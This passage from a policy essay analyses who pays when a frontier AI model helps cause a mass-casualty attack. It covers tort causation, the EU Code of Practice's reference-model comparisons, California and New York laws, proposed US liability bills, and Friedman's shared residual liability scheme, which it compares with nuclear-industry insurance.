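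The attacker's crime is another obstacle, because courts have often treated a deliberate crime as breaking the link between someone's carelessness and the harm. They make exceptions where the precaution was meant to prevent that crime, and some have held landlords liable for leaving tenants exposed to foreseeable assaults. This exception favours the victims, since a biology filter exists to stop people like the attacker. However, unlike a landlord with tenants, A may never have dealt with anyone the pathogen killed.

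No court appears to have decided whether a developer must compensate strangers for a mass-casualty attack, or whether it can defend itself by pointing to a rival's model. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counted a dozen cases against OpenAI in August 2026, with claims that ChatGPT had contributed to wrongful deaths, mental distress and a "dangerous public nuisance". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies' secrecy about testing and safety measures makes liability hard to establish.

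### When Europe accepts a comparison

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including help with weapons and large cyberattacks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), permits two comparisons with other models.

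A developer can skip some checks if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To use B's model as the reference for a particular risk, A would have to meet three conditions:

- B's model was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, or has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- A has "sufficient visibility into the model's characteristics", including its abilities and safeguards.
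- A has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risks from B's model are unacceptable.

The visibility condition will usually rule out a competitor's model. The code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models. It makes the same assumption about someone else's model only if the company has "access to all information that would be necessary" for a full assessment, including the weights. B is unlikely to give A that access. Even C's published weights might not be enough, because they don't show everything about how C trained the model.

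A must then compare its own model with the reference. The model passes only if A foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores at most negligibly higher on relevant tests, and no known difference in safeguards would materially raise the risk. A therefore couldn't call its unfiltered model as safe as B's filtered one.

If A passes, it can forgo outside evaluators before release and stop giving independent researchers special access after release. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, A also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety reports. A must still have safeguards. If B's model later no longer qualifies as a safe reference, A has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

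Companies will probably use this provision mostly for their own products. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the code, gives the example of a developer that releases large and small models together, shows that the largest is safe, and applies similar protections to the others. This is a sensible way to avoid duplicate work. It differs from a company's marginal-risk clause because it compares models with a safe one instead of one with lax safeguards.

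The code's other comparison does involve lax competitors. A model is exempt from the security requirements, which mainly protect its weights from theft, if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. Matching an open-weight model isn't enough. Like Google DeepMind's similar provision, the exemption is reasonable for protections against theft, and it doesn't extend to filters or refusal training.

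C's model could still affect A's safeguards indirectly. Developers may study what other models on the market can do when they estimate risk, and the code leaves them to propose and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. A might claim that its model adds little risk because C's is already available. The code doesn't expressly forbid this argument, but the AI Office would have reason to object, because A must show that its own model's risks are acceptable, with a margin for safeguards that fail.

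The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Z.ai aren't on the list, so they would have to show in some other way that any models covered by the AI Act comply with the law.

### American laws and proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". If A's model answers a dangerous question, A can therefore claim the exclusion because a textbook gives similar information, but not because C's model does.

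SB 53 holds a large developer to its own safety framework but doesn't require any particular filter. If the framework contains a marginal-risk clause, the developer can use it without violating the framework. If the developer adds such a clause later, it must publish and explain the change within 30 days.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and developers would surely have argued about whether a risk is unreasonable when a rival's model already poses it. Lawmakers later replaced that ban with rules close to California's. New York's rules take effect in January 2027.

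Congress has not settled the question nationally. The lawyer Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that there was "complete political gridlock in Washington". Legislators still disagreed about whether technology companies owe their users a duty of care on the narrower issue of children's online safety. The Schiff-Banks amendment would let developers coordinate on safeguards under antitrust law, but it does not address what they owe to victims.

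The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted two bills for states to adopt. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would treat advanced models as products and allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full award from any one of the companies responsible. This would help victims if C were bankrupt and A were not. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would impose strict liability, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Strict liability alone doesn't remove the need to prove causation, so A could still argue that C's model would have done the same damage.

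*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes almost the opposite. Government-supervised private bodies would certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Developer A would then answer to the certifier for its safeguards, so its responsibility would depend on whether the certifier accepted developer C's weak safeguards as an excuse.

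### Paying for a rival's catastrophe

Under all these laws, C can still do far more damage than it can pay for. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making the other developers pay the rest. The proposal is based on American guaranty associations, through which insurance companies cover some of the claims against an insurer that fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky that developer is.

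Suppose C's model causes $100 billion of damage and C can pay only $20 billion. If A counts as three times as risky as B, A owes $60 billion of the remaining $80 billion and B owes $20 billion. If the chance of this happening is 1 in 1,000 each year, C's weak safeguards now cost A an average of $60 million a year and B $20 million. Before, they cost A and B nothing directly.

A therefore has a reason to check C's safety work, even if it was previously content to leave such work to others. If spending $10 million to inspect C and install a filter would halve the risk, A would save $30 million, so it would pay for the work alone. Friedman also expects developers to share safety tools more freely, agree on outside audits and insure one another.

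But A and B could free-ride on each other's monitoring. If the same improvement cost $35 million and were worth $30 million to A and $10 million to B, neither would pay for it alone, although both could gain by sharing the cost. They would also need some power over C. Friedman suggests that the law creating the scheme could include an antitrust exemption for safety agreements, but an exemption wouldn't give A the right to enter C's offices, and a foreign developer might be outside the scheme.

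Friedman suggests measuring riskiness with a formula based on factors such as computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI. These mostly measure size. If A switched off its filter, none of them would go up, so A's share of the bill for C's catastrophe would stay the same. The formula would have to include tested safeguards to reward A for keeping them.

### Could sharing the bill make developers careless?

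C might take less care if A and B cover its losses, a problem known as moral hazard. Friedman's simplest solution is to make C pay everything it has before the others contribute anything. In the example, C still stands to lose $20 billion, as it would without the scheme, so its incentive to be careful is no weaker.

Friedman worries that bankrupting C could be a mistake if C is close to an important safety discovery, or if less scrupulous companies would buy its technology. The other developers could instead pay for any damage above a fixed amount. If that amount were $5 billion, C's expected loss would fall from $20 million a year to $5 million. A $10 million filter that removed the risk would then no longer be worth its cost to C. Friedman suggests restoring some of the incentive by treating the other developers' payments as loans that C has to repay, or by denying C government grants.

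Friedman also points out that moral hazard already exists, because a company that can't pay for a disaster leaves its victims with the loss. Shared liability would move that loss to rivals, who are better placed than the public to notice recklessness and would have more reason to complain about it. This is a good reply if the rivals can influence C's behavior, but otherwise they may pay for its carelessness without preventing any of it.

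Since the 1970s, American law has required owners of large nuclear reactors to contribute if an accident at anyone's reactor causes more damage than the first layer of insurance covers. This shared liability wasn't enough to make the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which it did only in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. However, an owner could then owe at most $5 million per reactor, compared with roughly $160 million now. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends that AI companies police one another before a disaster, but finds that the Frontier Model Forum falls far short of INPO.

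Reactor owners also insure one another through a non-profit company called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a similar mutual insurer for AI catastrophes. The comparison is imperfect because NEIL mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of shutting them down. A careless reactor owner may lose the reactor, but a developer keeps its model even if the model helps a poisoner, so AI companies would need stronger legal pressure to join. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue more generally that insurance probably won't make companies pay for the harm they cause unless they are liable for it.

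Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws a different lesson from nuclear power. Under this proposal, a single developer would be strictly and exclusively liable for a catastrophe, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Insurers would then do much of the monitoring that Friedman wants rivals to do. They would have less technical knowledge than A, but wouldn't be competing with C for customers.

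Friedman's scheme applies only after a court has found a developer liable. If A can avoid liability by showing that the attacker would otherwise have used C's model, and C can avoid it because the attacker didn't, the industry has no damages to share. A law creating the scheme could close this gap by making the developer whose model the attacker used liable, regardless of what other models were available.
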